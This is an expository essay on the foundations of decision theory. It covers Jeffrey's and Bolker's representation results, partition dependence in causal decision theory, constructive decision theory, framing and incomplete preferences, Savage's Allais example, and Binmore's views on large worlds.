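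Bolker's theorem is the counterpart in Jeffrey's theory to Savage's representation theorem. If an agent's preferences among propositions satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and desirabilities that fit those preferences and obey the averaging rule. The characteristic axiom is that if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" is never better than both or worse than both. For example, someone who prefers visiting one museum to visiting another should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two.

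A second axiom, Impartiality, makes it possible to learn about an agent's probabilities from her preferences. Suppose p and q are each worth 0, and r, which excludes both, is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.2. If p also has a probability of 0.2, "p or r" is worth 5. If q has a probability of 0.6, "q or r" is worth only 2.5, because r accounts for less of its probability. So an agent who prefers "p or r" to "q or r" must think p less likely than q. If she thinks p and q equally likely, she is indifferent between the two disjunctions, and Impartiality requires this to hold whichever r she uses. Jeffrey acknowledged that "the axiom is there because we need it", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

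Even with this axiom, the preferences usually fit more than one set of numbers. Suppose Jones, from the previous section, cares only about whether he gets his holiday. Here, whatever he already takes for certain has desirability zero.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the holiday | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Desirability of the holiday | 3 | 2 |
| Desirability of no holiday | −2 | −3 |

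Both sets rank every proposition in the same order. In the first, the holiday is unlikely and would delight him, while in the second it is likely and missing it would hurt. Bolker's equations turn the first set into the second by multiplying each probability P(X) by 1 + c × V(X), where c is a constant, and dividing each desirability by the same amount, apart from the choice of unit. Here c is 1/6, so the probability of the holiday goes from 0.4 to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Any c works as long as 1 + c × V(X) stays safely above zero for every proposition. The ambiguity disappears only if the agent's preferences are unbounded.

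The ambiguity doesn't affect Jones's choices, since both sets recommend the same acts. But it matters to anyone who hoped to infer his beliefs from his preferences, because his preferences don't even determine whether he thinks the holiday is more likely than not. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be a main reason economists have largely ignored the theory.

Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point. He says that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still find some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another, so beliefs cannot depend on how strongly a person wants things. He adds that rival theories get unique probabilities only by assuming implausibly rich sets of options, including Savage's constant acts. He proposes asking the agent directly which of two propositions she is more confident in. If these comparisons obey the standard axioms of comparative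 probability and fit her preferences, exactly one set of probabilities remains. In the example, a single answer would be enough, because if Jones thinks the holiday is less likely than not, that rules out the second set.

This seems a reasonable concession, but it changes how the theorem can help specify a decision problem. Savage hoped to derive probabilities from preferences. In Joyce's version, the agent has to supply judgements of probability herself, and we can use the theory to check whether they are consistent with her other judgements and preferences.

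### Invariance in causal decision theory

Jeffrey read "given A" as ordinary conditional probability, so his formula counts whatever an act is evidence of, even things the act cannot influence. Causal decision theorists reject this for choices between acts, but some of their formulas give different answers depending on how the possibilities are partitioned.

Titelbaum describes a drinker who is considering a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one and more likely to become smokers, but the drink has no effect on personality. Let the drink be worth 1 and becoming a smoker −100. Suppose for simplicity that people with the personality all become smokers and nobody else does. The drinker gives himself a 0.5 chance of having it, which would rise to 0.8 on the news that he orders and fall to 0.2 on the news that he doesn't. One causal recipe multiplies the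 plain probability of each cell by Jeffrey's desirability for the act within that cell:

- With two cells, "addictive" and "not addictive", ordering scores 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × 1 = −49 and abstaining scores −50, so he orders.
- With one cell that covers everything, ordering scores 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79 and abstaining scores −20, so he abstains.

The forum question *Decision theory and partition dependence* asks for a case of this kind, and notes that the causal theories of David Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel must specify which partitions are adequate. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis called a partition rich when adding a hypothesis about what depends on the agent's acts does not change the value of an act in any cell. The agent would therefore need to know that she had described enough before she could start calculating, which is the difficulty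 Jeffrey had removed.

Joyce's solution is to use the same probabilities throughout. Let P_A be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she were to do A. He uses them to weight the cells and also to average within each cell:

U(A) = sum over all cells B of P_A(B) × U(A and B).

If we suppose that the drinker orders the drink, his chance of an addictive personality stays at 0.5, so ordering scores −49 with one cell or with two. P_A obeys the laws of probability, so the products add up as they did in the job-offer table. Joyce concludes that causal and evidential theorists agree about how values fit together, and differ only over which supposition to use when judging an act. But the repair assumes that the agent has definite probabilities on that supposition.

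### Whether an agent needs a utility function over complete worlds

Every proposition in Bolker's theorem divides into more specific ones, so none describes a world completely. This suggests the stronger conclusion that a rational agent need not have a utility function over complete worlds.

Jeffrey's agent can value "my friend is well" directly and ask later how it relates to particles, just as people valued their friends long before anyone had heard of quarks. The opposing view takes utility to be a function of the whole physical state of the universe, and treats the value of anything else as an average of the utilities of those states. An agent of that kind would have to identify people and friendships in an arrangement of particles before she could value them. She would also need a new utility function each time physicists revised their list of what the universe contains.

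A further argument is that an agent's expectations can be easy to calculate even when no program can always work out the utility of a complete world. Suppose she can press a button on any day, forever. Pressing it at some time is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A complete world is then an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day she presses and 0s elsewhere. Given a string of zeros, a program would have to read on forever in case a 1 turned up. Now say she gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. At the start her prospects are worth 0. After one day without a press, the chance that she ever will is 1/3, and her prospects are worth −3.3. After three days they are worth −7.8. Pressing now is worth 10, so she should press, and she can work this out without evaluating any complete world.

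The argument about computing is weaker than it looks, because it relies on probabilities chosen to make the expectations easy to calculate. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random on the first day, and a machine presses the button if and when the program halts. The chance of a press by any given day is computable, but no program can calculate the chance that the button is ever pressed, because that would mean solving the halting problem. Under Joyce's statement of the theory, that chance must equal the sum of the chances of a press on each of the infinitely many days, so the agent cannot substitute a more convenient number.

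A defender of utility functions can also deny that worlds have to be physical. The agent could define utility over two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and represent particles only in her beliefs. This is in effect Savage's small world, and it works as long as she cares only about those two outcomes. When she finds another fact that matters, she needs a larger set of outcomes and a way to relate the new values to the old ones. Jeffrey's rule relates the values of propositions she already has, but it doesn't determine how she should acquire new concepts, or what a proposition about friends is worth to her once she has learned that friends consist of particles.

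Jeffrey's theory shows that utilities over complete worlds are unnecessary, but not that using them is a mistake. Anyone who has them can average them to get desirabilities that obey his rule.

### Where the coarse values come from

Partition invariance relates the judgements of one coherent agent at one time. If the woman with the job offer values liking the work at 10 and gives the cases within it the values and probabilities in the table, her numbers agree. But people usually assign a value to a coarse cell first and consider the cases within it later. Suppose she then finds that, if she likes the work, a long commute is as likely as a short one and would make the move worth only 4. The cell is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, not 10, and the move is worth 0.7 × 8 − 1.5 = 4.1. If staying put is worth 5, she should now decline the job, although she would have accepted it when she valued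 the cell at 10.

Under the rule, she can't keep all of these numbers, but the rule doesn't determine whether she was wrong about the 10, the 4 or the even odds. According to Thoma, Jeffrey's theory gives the same advice at every level of detail provided that the agent values the coarse propositions correctly. Joyce similarly thinks an agent may rely on a small-world decision to the extent that she is justified in believing a grand-world one would come out the same. The hard part in Jeffrey's theory is putting the right number on a coarse cell, whereas in Savage's it was choosing a good small world. In either theory, a cook who has never heard of food poisoning will assign the wrong value to "I break the egg into the bowl".

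Finer numbers are not necessarily better. Someone who has moved for work five times may have a sound sense of what a new job is worth to her, based on things she couldn't list. If she replaces that sense with a sum over the two or three factors that come to mind, she may lose information, especially since how people divide up possibilities can affect how likely they judge them to be. Thoma also points out that an agent might reasonably act on a small-world decision even if she is fairly certain that the grand-world decision would differ, provided the result is close enough and saves her effort.

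Jeffrey's view would be sufficient in practice if coarse values stayed the same when people refined them, or changed too little to alter the choice. Before looking closer, the woman thought moving was worth 5.5 and staying 5. The cell for liking the work has a weight of 0.7, so its value could fall by about 0.7 before staying became the better option. When she examined it, it fell by 2. If her coarse values often shift that much, she has reason to keep refining whenever two acts are close. If they seldom shift by more than half a unit, she could have stopped at the first line of the table. She could find out how much they usually shift by comparing her values before and after a closer look in a record of past decisions, at least for the refinements she thought to make.

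## The constructive view: the decision maker builds the problem

When the woman with the job offer lowered her value for liking the work from 10 to 8, she may have discovered what she had wanted all along, or she may have had no settled value until she thought about the commute. On the constructive view, an agent forms many of her preferences while deliberating, along with her probabilities and her list of things that might happen. Savage's and Jeffrey's theorems, by contrast, start from preferences the agent already has.

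### Expected utility as an argument by analogy

The statistician Glenn Shafer set out this view in *Savage Revisited* (1986). Experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, but most theorists thought this irrelevant because Savage had offered the postulates as a standard for choice, not a description of it. Shafer argued that Savage's case for the standard relies on factual assumptions that the experiments had refuted. For example, Savage wanted people to check their preferences against one another, which they can do only if they have preferences.

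Shafer kept expected utility but treated it as one kind of argument among others, an argument by analogy. In his view, someone who calculates expected utilities compares her decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, who knows every way the dice can fall, how likely each is, and what it pays. A cook who puts the chance of rot at 5% is treating the sixth egg as a draw from an urn with one black ball in twenty. The comparison to a game of chance is a strong argument for choosing one act over another if the cook has broken hundreds of eggs from the same farm. It is much weaker for an entrepreneur whose profits depend on competitors who don't exist yet. In some cases, Shafer thought, a different kind of argument will be more convincing.

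The introduction to *Savage Revisited* credits Savage with helping to free subjective probability from an exaggerated insistence on frequencies. By the 1980s, though, most statisticians accepted the need for subjective judgement. Shafer thought the claim that expected utility is the only rational standard had become harmful, because it held back other tools for judging probability and value.

Savage could have accepted much of this, since he too left the choice of a small world to judgement. He and Shafer still disagree about a person who completes the analysis and rejects its answer. Savage holds that she has broken a requirement of rationality, while Shafer thinks she may have found the analogy with a gambler unconvincing. A defender of Savage can object that this lets anyone escape an unwelcome answer too easily, by calling the analogy weak. That is a real danger, but a person can reduce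 it by judging the analogy before she does the calculation.

### Choices as short programs

Shafer's view is informal, but Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) formalized part of it in *Constructive Decision Theory*. They point out that real choices don't come with a ready-made set of states. For example, an investor considering whether to buy 100 shares of IBM constructs the states herself when she asks in what circumstances this would turn out better than buying something else. So they begin with descriptions of choices and derive the states and outcomes.

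The investor has a finite list of basic choices, such as "buy IBM" and "buy Google", and a finite list of basic tests. A test is a yes-or-no question about the world, such as whether her broker recommends IBM. She can combine tests using "and" and "not", and choices using "if ... then ... else", to write short programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google". Programs can contain other programs, so she could replace "buy Google" with an instruction that depends on whether the economy will be strong next year.

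Two basic tests have four complete sets of answers, and n tests have 2^n. Each set determines which basic choice a program leads to. These sets will serve as the states, although nobody has yet specified what results from owning IBM shares or how likely the broker is to recommend them.

The main axiom, cancellation, restricts how the investor may rank programs. Take one test and four programs:

| Program | Broker recommends IBM | Broker doesn't |
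|---|---|---|
| A1 | IBM | bonds |
| A2 | Google | cash |
| B1 | Google | bonds |
| B2 | IBM | cash |

If the broker recommends IBM, the pair of A programs and the pair of B programs each lead to one purchase of IBM and one of Google. If the broker doesn't, each pair leads to one purchase of bonds and one holding of cash. The two pairs therefore give the same results in either case, so it would be odd to prefer A1 to B1 and also A2 to B2. Cancellation rules this out by requiring that if the investor likes A1 at least as much as B1, she likes B2 at least as much as A2. The axiom applies in the same way to lists of any length.

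Cancellation implies both transitivity and Savage's principle that a preference between two acts should not depend on the cases in which they agree, but it is stronger than the two combined. Suppose the investor prefers "IBM if recommended, else Google" to the reverse, and "Google if recommended, else bonds" to the reverse. Cancellation then requires her to like "IBM if recommended, else bonds" at least as much as its reverse. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking that satisfies transitivity and Savage's principle but violates cancellation in this way.

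Their theorem applies to any set of programs that the investor can rank completely. Her ranking satisfies cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which she always prefers the program with the higher expected utility. A second version allows programs that randomise, such as "buy IBM with probability 0.3, otherwise buy Google". It needs an extra continuity axiom, but it also determines the programs' expected utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

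A psychologist who gives someone a word problem usually has a table of acts, states and outcomes in mind. If the answers violate expected utility, the participant may have chosen inconsistently or may have had a different table in mind. Cancellation applies directly to the choices as worded, so the psychologist can test it without guessing at the participant's table.

### Two wordings of the same survival figures

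Blume and colleagues apply their theory to an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 were alive at three points in time, and the other read how many had died by each point.

| Patients out of 100 | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
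| After the treatment period | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Both groups had the same information, since 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. But 18% of those who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice of at least 26% of people.

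In the theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and the language itself doesn't make them equivalent. The decision maker also takes some sentences for granted, which Blume and colleagues call her theory of the world. If these include the rule that k survivors out of 100 means 100 − k deaths, cancellation requires her to treat the two descriptions alike. If they don't, she can choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other and still count as maximising expected utility. Her states will then include some that a doctor would call impossible, in which 90 patients live but it is false that 10 die. The probability of those states measures how far her view of the problem departs from the doctor's.

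Blume and colleagues extend this to people who miss purely logical equivalences. They allow states in which a sentence and its negation are both true, or neither is, and their theorems still hold as long as only finitely many sentences appear in the choices. They also cite an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people offered more for hypothetical insurance against hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason". The second policy covers everything the first does, so these buyers cannot have worked out how the two descriptions relate.

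That explanation fits the insurance buyers better than the lung-cancer group. Nearly all adults know that if 90 people out of 100 survive, the other 10 die, but they may still find a sentence about deaths more frightening. One could test this by asking people whether the two sets of figures are equivalent and then looking only at those who say yes. If their choices still depended on the wording, they would violate cancellation, and the claim that they were maximising expected utility over unusual states would be false.

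Even where the explanation works, it doesn't tell a patient which treatment to have. Blume and colleagues say they take no position on whether people ought to recognise such equivalences. They show that framing effects alone don't refute expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they don't show that those choices are wise.

### Acts described by what they bring about

In the investor's programs, only the tests have internal structure. "Buy IBM" is only a label, and the theorem can assign it any results. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) describe acts in the same language as tests. Their basic act, do(φ), is to make the sentence φ true. For example, a policymaker considering a $15 minimum wage compares do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing.

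The description leaves much unspecified, since businesses might close or replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern resolve this with a selection function, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used to analyse sentences about what would have happened. From each starting state, do(φ) leads to the closest state in which φ is true, and the policymaker's own preferences determine what counts as closest. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to a strong labour market, in which the closest state with the higher wage has no job losses and a utility of 8. She gives a 40% chance to a weak one, in which the closest such state has many closures and a utility of 2. Raising the wage then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. A colleague with the same probabilities and utilities who expects closures in both cases would give it an expected utility of 2.

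According to the theorem, she chooses as if she first made each vague act definite and then maximised expected utility, provided her preferences satisfy cancellation and some further axioms about selection. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends this result to plans with several steps, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers.

Jeffrey's agent deals with a vague act by averaging over the ways it might turn out. In the constructive view, an act leads from each starting state to exactly one result. If the policymaker doubts whether businesses would close, she has to express that doubt as uncertainty about the present state of the economy. This is workable, but it assumes a lot about how acts produce their effects.

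### What a person still has to supply

The theorem removes states and outcomes from the description of the problem but keeps the list of tests, so it doesn't help the cook who has never heard of food poisoning. Blume and colleagues compare this list to Savage's states, since both are part of the description from the start. They leave the question of how someone learns new tests to later work.

The theory can, however, add a state that the decision maker has no words for. Suppose an investor prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google and prefers the shares to $0, and those two sums are the only outcomes allowed. With a single state, the shares would have to be exactly as good as one of the sums. With two equally likely states, they can be worth $50,000 in one and $0 in the other. An observer could call these states "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment", even if the investor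 never thinks in those terms.

She also needs preferences among programs. The theorem asks for fewer of these than Savage's does, because it applies to any set of programs, including the handful that she is really choosing between. But a small set reveals little about her probabilities. Suppose an investor has one test and two basic choices, and ranks the four possible programs like this:

1. Buy IBM whatever the broker recommends.
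2. Buy IBM if the broker recommends it, else Google.
3. Buy Google if the broker recommends IBM, else IBM.
4. Buy Google whatever the broker recommends.

If IBM shares are equally good in both states, and so are Google shares, this ranking fits any probability of a recommendation above one half, whether 51% or 99%.

If the shares can be worth different amounts in different states, as the convertible was to Jones, even that limit disappears. The ranking then determines, at most, how much each choice contributes to the total in each state. If buying IBM after a recommendation contributes 5, that could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 10, or 0.1 times 50, provided that "IBM shares after a recommendation" counts as a separate outcome.

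Blume and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that expected utility does not come "for free" and that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. The theorem therefore does not specify the problem on its own. As with Savage's theorem, the probabilities and utilities that fit the investor's choices may not match her beliefs and values.

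The investor may also have less reason to satisfy cancellation when she has assembled the states herself. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that Savage's axioms are more compelling for states that a problem naturally provides, such as the numbered tickets in a lottery, than for states that an analyst has constructed. The investor constructed her states by combining answers to whatever questions occurred to her, so she may reasonably have less confidence in comparisons that depend on them.

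### Whether there are utilities to find

These theorems assume that a person's preferences are consistent, but people's answers often depend on how the question is asked. Psychologists have found one such inconsistency, called preference reversal, in choices between bets. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. In a typical reversal, a person chooses the first bet when offered both, but would sell the first for as little as $8 and the second for no less than $12. Taken at face value, her choice implies that she prefers the first bet and her prices imply that she prefers the second, so no utility function fits both.

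She may have made a mistake in one of her answers, or she may have no fixed view about how much extra money makes up for a lower chance of winning. A question about which bet to take could draw her attention to the chances, while a question about price draws it to the dollars. If she has no fixed view, neither answer misreports a preference she already had. Blume and colleagues cite work by Eliaz and Ok arguing that reversals are compatible with rational choice if preferences can be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

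The lung-cancer figures show how this can happen. Suppose a patient's utility is w for being alive after one year and a further 1 − w for being alive after five, where w is between 0 and 1. The two treatments score as follows:

- Surgery: 0.68 × w + 0.34 × (1 − w)
- Radiation: 0.77 × w + 0.22 × (1 − w)

Surgery is better if w is below about 0.57, and radiation is better if it is above. A patient who has never weighed the near future against the further one may be able to say only that w is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. She then has a set of utility functions, some of which favour surgery and some radiation. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, she prefers one option to another only if every combination of utilities and probabilities in her set favours it. She would prefer a treatment that kept 80 patients alive after one year and 40 after five to either surgery or radiation, but she has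 no preference between those two.

Her indecision differs from indifference. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to radiation would make her prefer it. But if radiation kept 23 patients alive after five years instead of 22, the dividing line would move from 0.57 to 0.55, which is still inside her range, so she would remain undecided.

This patient will have one treatment or the other, but her choice doesn't mean that she preferred it. She may have run out of time to think, or followed her doctor's suggestion. So the fact that people eventually choose, which some theorists cite in defense of complete preferences, doesn't show that their preferences are complete. Blume and colleagues list several other reasons a comparison might stay unresolved, including the amount of computation required and an incomplete list of options. They note that Savage discussed how hard it is to tell incompleteness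 from indifference, although he went on to assume completeness.

Their theory can still represent incomplete preferences, and can do so with a single utility function if each state also specifies one way of completing the patient's preferences. She is then uncertain about her own preferences as well as about the world, and when she settles a comparison she updates her probabilities as she would after learning a fact. This doesn't show that she had a hidden preference all along, because the mathematics is the same whether she discovers a preference or forms one.

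The philosopher L. A. Paul presents a harder case, that of experiences a person has never had. People deciding whether to have a first child can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but Paul argues that they cannot know what it will be like for them, and so cannot assign it a value by imagining it. Having a child may also change what they care about, so that they value the outcome differently as parents than they did when they made the choice.

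A defender of expected utility can treat "I would love it" and "I would hate it" as two states and estimate their probabilities from how other parents have fared. This answers much of the first difficulty. A cook who has never been seriously ill could learn about illness from patients in the same way. The second difficulty remains, because knowing how her preferences would change doesn't tell a decision maker whether to use her present or later ones. She can include a weight for each in the table, but she must first decide the weights.

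### Savage's lunch with Allais

The best reply to all this is that preferences become more stable when people examine them, and Savage supplied a famous example. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how the economist Maurice Allais gave him two hypothetical choices over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. In Savage's later version, the first was between these gambles:

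- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

The second choice was between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and winning $500,000 a utility of x. Preferring Gamble 1 means x is greater than 0.1 + 0.89x, so 0.11x is greater than 0.1. Preferring Gamble 4 means 0.1 is greater than 0.11x. These two inequalities can't both be true, so Savage's choices contradicted his own theory.

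He responded by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, neither choice affects the payoff. If it is between 1 and 11, each choice is between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage considered those two options, found that he preferred the sure sum, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answer, but wrote that he had "corrected an error".

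Dietrich and colleagues think this is a real example of someone reasoning his way to consistency. Savage formed a preference about the first eleven tickets, noticed that the others didn't matter, and combined the two, without starting from the premise that rationality required him to change his mind. Dietrich and colleagues argue that his reasoning doesn't support the further assumption, made by many economists, that people who choose inconsistently have consistent preferences concealed by mistakes. Someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x has to change something, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which of the three choices was the mistake.

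Savage's result also depended on the table he drew. Suppose Gamble 3 pays on tickets 1 to 11, as before, but Gamble 4 pays on tickets 12 to 21. Both gambles still offer the chances Allais described. The choice now makes no difference if the winning ticket is between 22 and 100. If it is between 1 and 21, Gamble 3 gives about a 52% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 about a 48% chance of $2,500,000. Most people would surely take the second, so the reasoning that led Savage to Gamble 3 would lead them to Gamble 4. Savage could reply that each gamble has the same expected utility however the tickets are arranged, so a person who accepts expected utility theory must still change one of her original answers. But she could keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1.

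Careful questioning can therefore make preferences consistent without showing that there was only one consistent set to find. The lung-cancer patient could check how settled her preferences were beforehand by estimating w twice, on different days, once by choosing between imaginary treatments described by survival and once between treatments described by mortality. If both estimates were about 0.65, she would have good reason to trust them and choose radiation. If one was 0.45 and the other 0.65, further questions might bring them together, but the final figure could depend on which description she had seen last.

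## The sceptics' view: expected utility fails in large worlds

The lung-cancer patient could check her judgements against each other because she had only one number to settle. The economist Ken Binmore thinks that in many decisions people cannot check their judgements thoroughly enough for consistency to be worth much. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, and that economists are wrong to treat it as the standard of rationality everywhere. He quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory where a person cannot consider every possibility before she acts.

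Savage aimed those words at the idea of planning a whole life in one decision, so we can't tell from the quotations whether he would have objected to, say, an entrepreneur using expected utility to choose a business plan. But Binmore also has an argument that doesn't depend on what Savage meant.

### How judgements become consistent

Consistency doesn't make judgements accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still be wrong about the wheel. Physicists also get accurate predictions without consistency. They know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. On Binmore's reading of Savage, consistency is valuable because of the work a person does to achieve it.

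Suppose an entrepreneur gives her product a 60% chance of success. She thinks a trial in one shop is as likely to go well as badly, and that she would put the chance at 70% after a good trial and 20% after a bad one. Those judgements about the trial imply a 45% chance now, not 60%, so at least one of her judgements has to change. She revises the ones she trusts least, to 40% after a bad trial and 55% now. Binmore calls this "massaging", and she would have to do it for everything she might learn. When she has finished, a single set of initial probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule, will reproduce all her revised judgements. Bayes' rule then only saves her from having to remember them, because she has already worked out what she would believe in each case.

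Twenty yes-or-no findings have about a million possible combinations, which a decision-maker could list but not consider one by one. In a large world, she can't examine all the relevant possibilities in advance. She can't even list them, because she doesn't know, for example, what a competitor might invent. She can still choose initial probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Her judgements will be consistent, but their consistency will no longer be a sign that she has thought the matter through.

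Binmore compares economists who apply Savage's postulates everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole earth. In a field, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure. But a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the earth from each other, has three right angles, totalling 270 degrees. Euclid's geometry assumes a flat surface, which does no harm in a field. Savage's theory similarly assumes that the agent has finished checking her judgements. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a surveyor can measure Euclid's error and switch to a geometry that predicts better, but nobody has a comparable measurement for decisions in large worlds. Binmore himself says that Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other available.

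### Changing one's mind after a surprise

Binmore also argues that a surprise can make it reasonable to abandon Bayesian updating. Suppose a bank's risk manager assigns a 4% probability to a nationwide fall in house prices. She splits this into 3% for a fall whose losses stay with a few lenders and 1% for one whose losses spread through the banking system. If prices do fall, Bayes' rule divides both figures by 0.04, giving 75% and 25%. The rule can never change which of two possibilities is more likely when both imply what she has learned.

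But she divided the 4% in a hurry, because a nationwide fall seemed so unlikely. Now that it has happened, she works out which banks owe money to which and concludes that the losses will probably spread. Binmore says she would be foolish not to think again, and he cites the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as a spectacular example of such a surprise.

He is right about that, but the manager can still maximise expected utility with her new probabilities. The argument counts against sticking to hasty initial probabilities, and against expected utility only if she has no new probabilities to use.

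### Three ways the table can fail

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's table, and calls a decision a large world if it involves any of them. An example from Gilboa and colleagues can illustrate all three. A public health official is deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself.

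Drechsler's first kind is ambiguity, in which the agent cannot settle on a single probability function. The official has this problem if the data fit a one-in-a-million risk of death about as well as a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk. Under option uncertainty, the agent cannot say which outcome an act would have in a given state. Even if the official knew the virus would spread this winter, she might not know how the vaccine would affect babies who already had another illness. Under state space uncertainty, the list of states is incomplete, so something not on it could happen, such as a side effect nobody has imagined.

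The official could try to turn option uncertainty into ordinary uncertainty by defining each state by what every act would lead to. With two acts and three possible results for each, she would have nine states, and far more hypothetical acts to rank than the 36 in the omelette problem. Gilboa and colleagues also object that she could never find out which state was the true one, since she will either add the vaccine or not, and so will see the result of only one act. Drechsler instead models option uncertainty directly. If people dislike option uncertainty and the status quo has none, they will tend to favour the status quo.

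As for ambiguity, Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational for the official to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as if she knew it. Savage's postulates allow this, and even allow someone to be certain that smoking is harmless, a belief that no evidence could then change. Gilboa and colleagues want beliefs to fit both the evidence and each other, and they accept that the official may have no perfectly rational choice. She could follow the usual medical practice or guard against the worst case.

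The best-known evidence about ambiguity comes from bets on an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet against red than against black. No single probability function fits both preferences. But Binmore points out that this world is about as small as a world can be. He also cites experiments that found little of this behaviour, and thinks the crucial factor was that people had less reason to suspect a rigged draw. The preferences may therefore reflect distrust of the draw more than any feature of large worlds.

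### Binmore's minimal extension

In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) proposes a rule for choosing when a person has just been surprised by new possibilities and has no probabilities for them. He imagines a blind anthropologist from Mars listening at a roulette table. At first the players bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high numbers (19 to 36), and she comes to assign each a probability of one half. Then a newcomer starts betting on odd and even.

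She can still limit the probability of a new event by using the old ones. Its lower probability is the highest probability of any old event that guarantees it, and its upper probability is the lowest probability of any old event that it guarantees. Binmore's substitute for a probability is a weighted average of the two:

value of event = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability,

where α is between 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses α = 1/2. The final two rows suppose that players have also started betting on the three columns of the roulette layout, each of which mixes low and high numbers.

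| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Odd and low | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First column | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First or second column | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Binmore uses coin tosses to argue against an α below 1/2, which a cautious person might prefer. Suppose the Martian tosses two fair coins. If the ball lands on odd, she wins if the first coin is heads, and if it lands on even, she wins if the second is heads. She has a 50% chance of winning wherever the ball lands, so the gamble should be worth the same as a single toss. She is sure to win only if both coins land heads, so the lower probability of winning is 1/4. She is sure to lose only if both land tails, so the upper probability is 3/4. With α = 0.3 the gamble would be worth 0.4, and only α = 1/2 makes it worth 1/2, the same as a single toss.

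The values of the three columns add up to 1.5, so Binmore can't use them as weights in the ordinary expected utility sum. Instead he uses what he calls expectant utility. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and a gamble pays a prize worth 0.6 on the first column, 0.3 on the second and 0 on the third. His formula in effect replaces each prize with an independent lottery ticket of the same value, so the 0.6 prize becomes a 60% chance of the best outcome. Both tickets lose with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Otherwise the Martian has a bet on one or two columns, which is worth 1/2 either way, so the gamble is worth 0.72 × 1/2 = 0.36.

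Under this method, a bet on two columns is worth no more than a bet on one of them, although it wins in more cases. The value of a gamble can also depend on how the Martian lists the possibilities. A prize worth 0.6 on either of the first two columns gives 0.84 × 1/2 = 0.42 if she lists those columns separately, but 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 if she lists them as one. Binmore accepts this and requires her to fix the partition before she calculates. He argues that after a surprise her descriptions of the prizes are uncertain too, so she may reasonably doubt that two ways of writing down a gamble are equivalent. But her valuations then depend on the partition, which Jeffrey's rule avoids.

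Binmore intends the Martian to use expectant utility only until she has heard enough spins to form probabilities for the new events. It helps her only once she has heard of odd and even, and she has no way to allow for them before the newcomer arrives.

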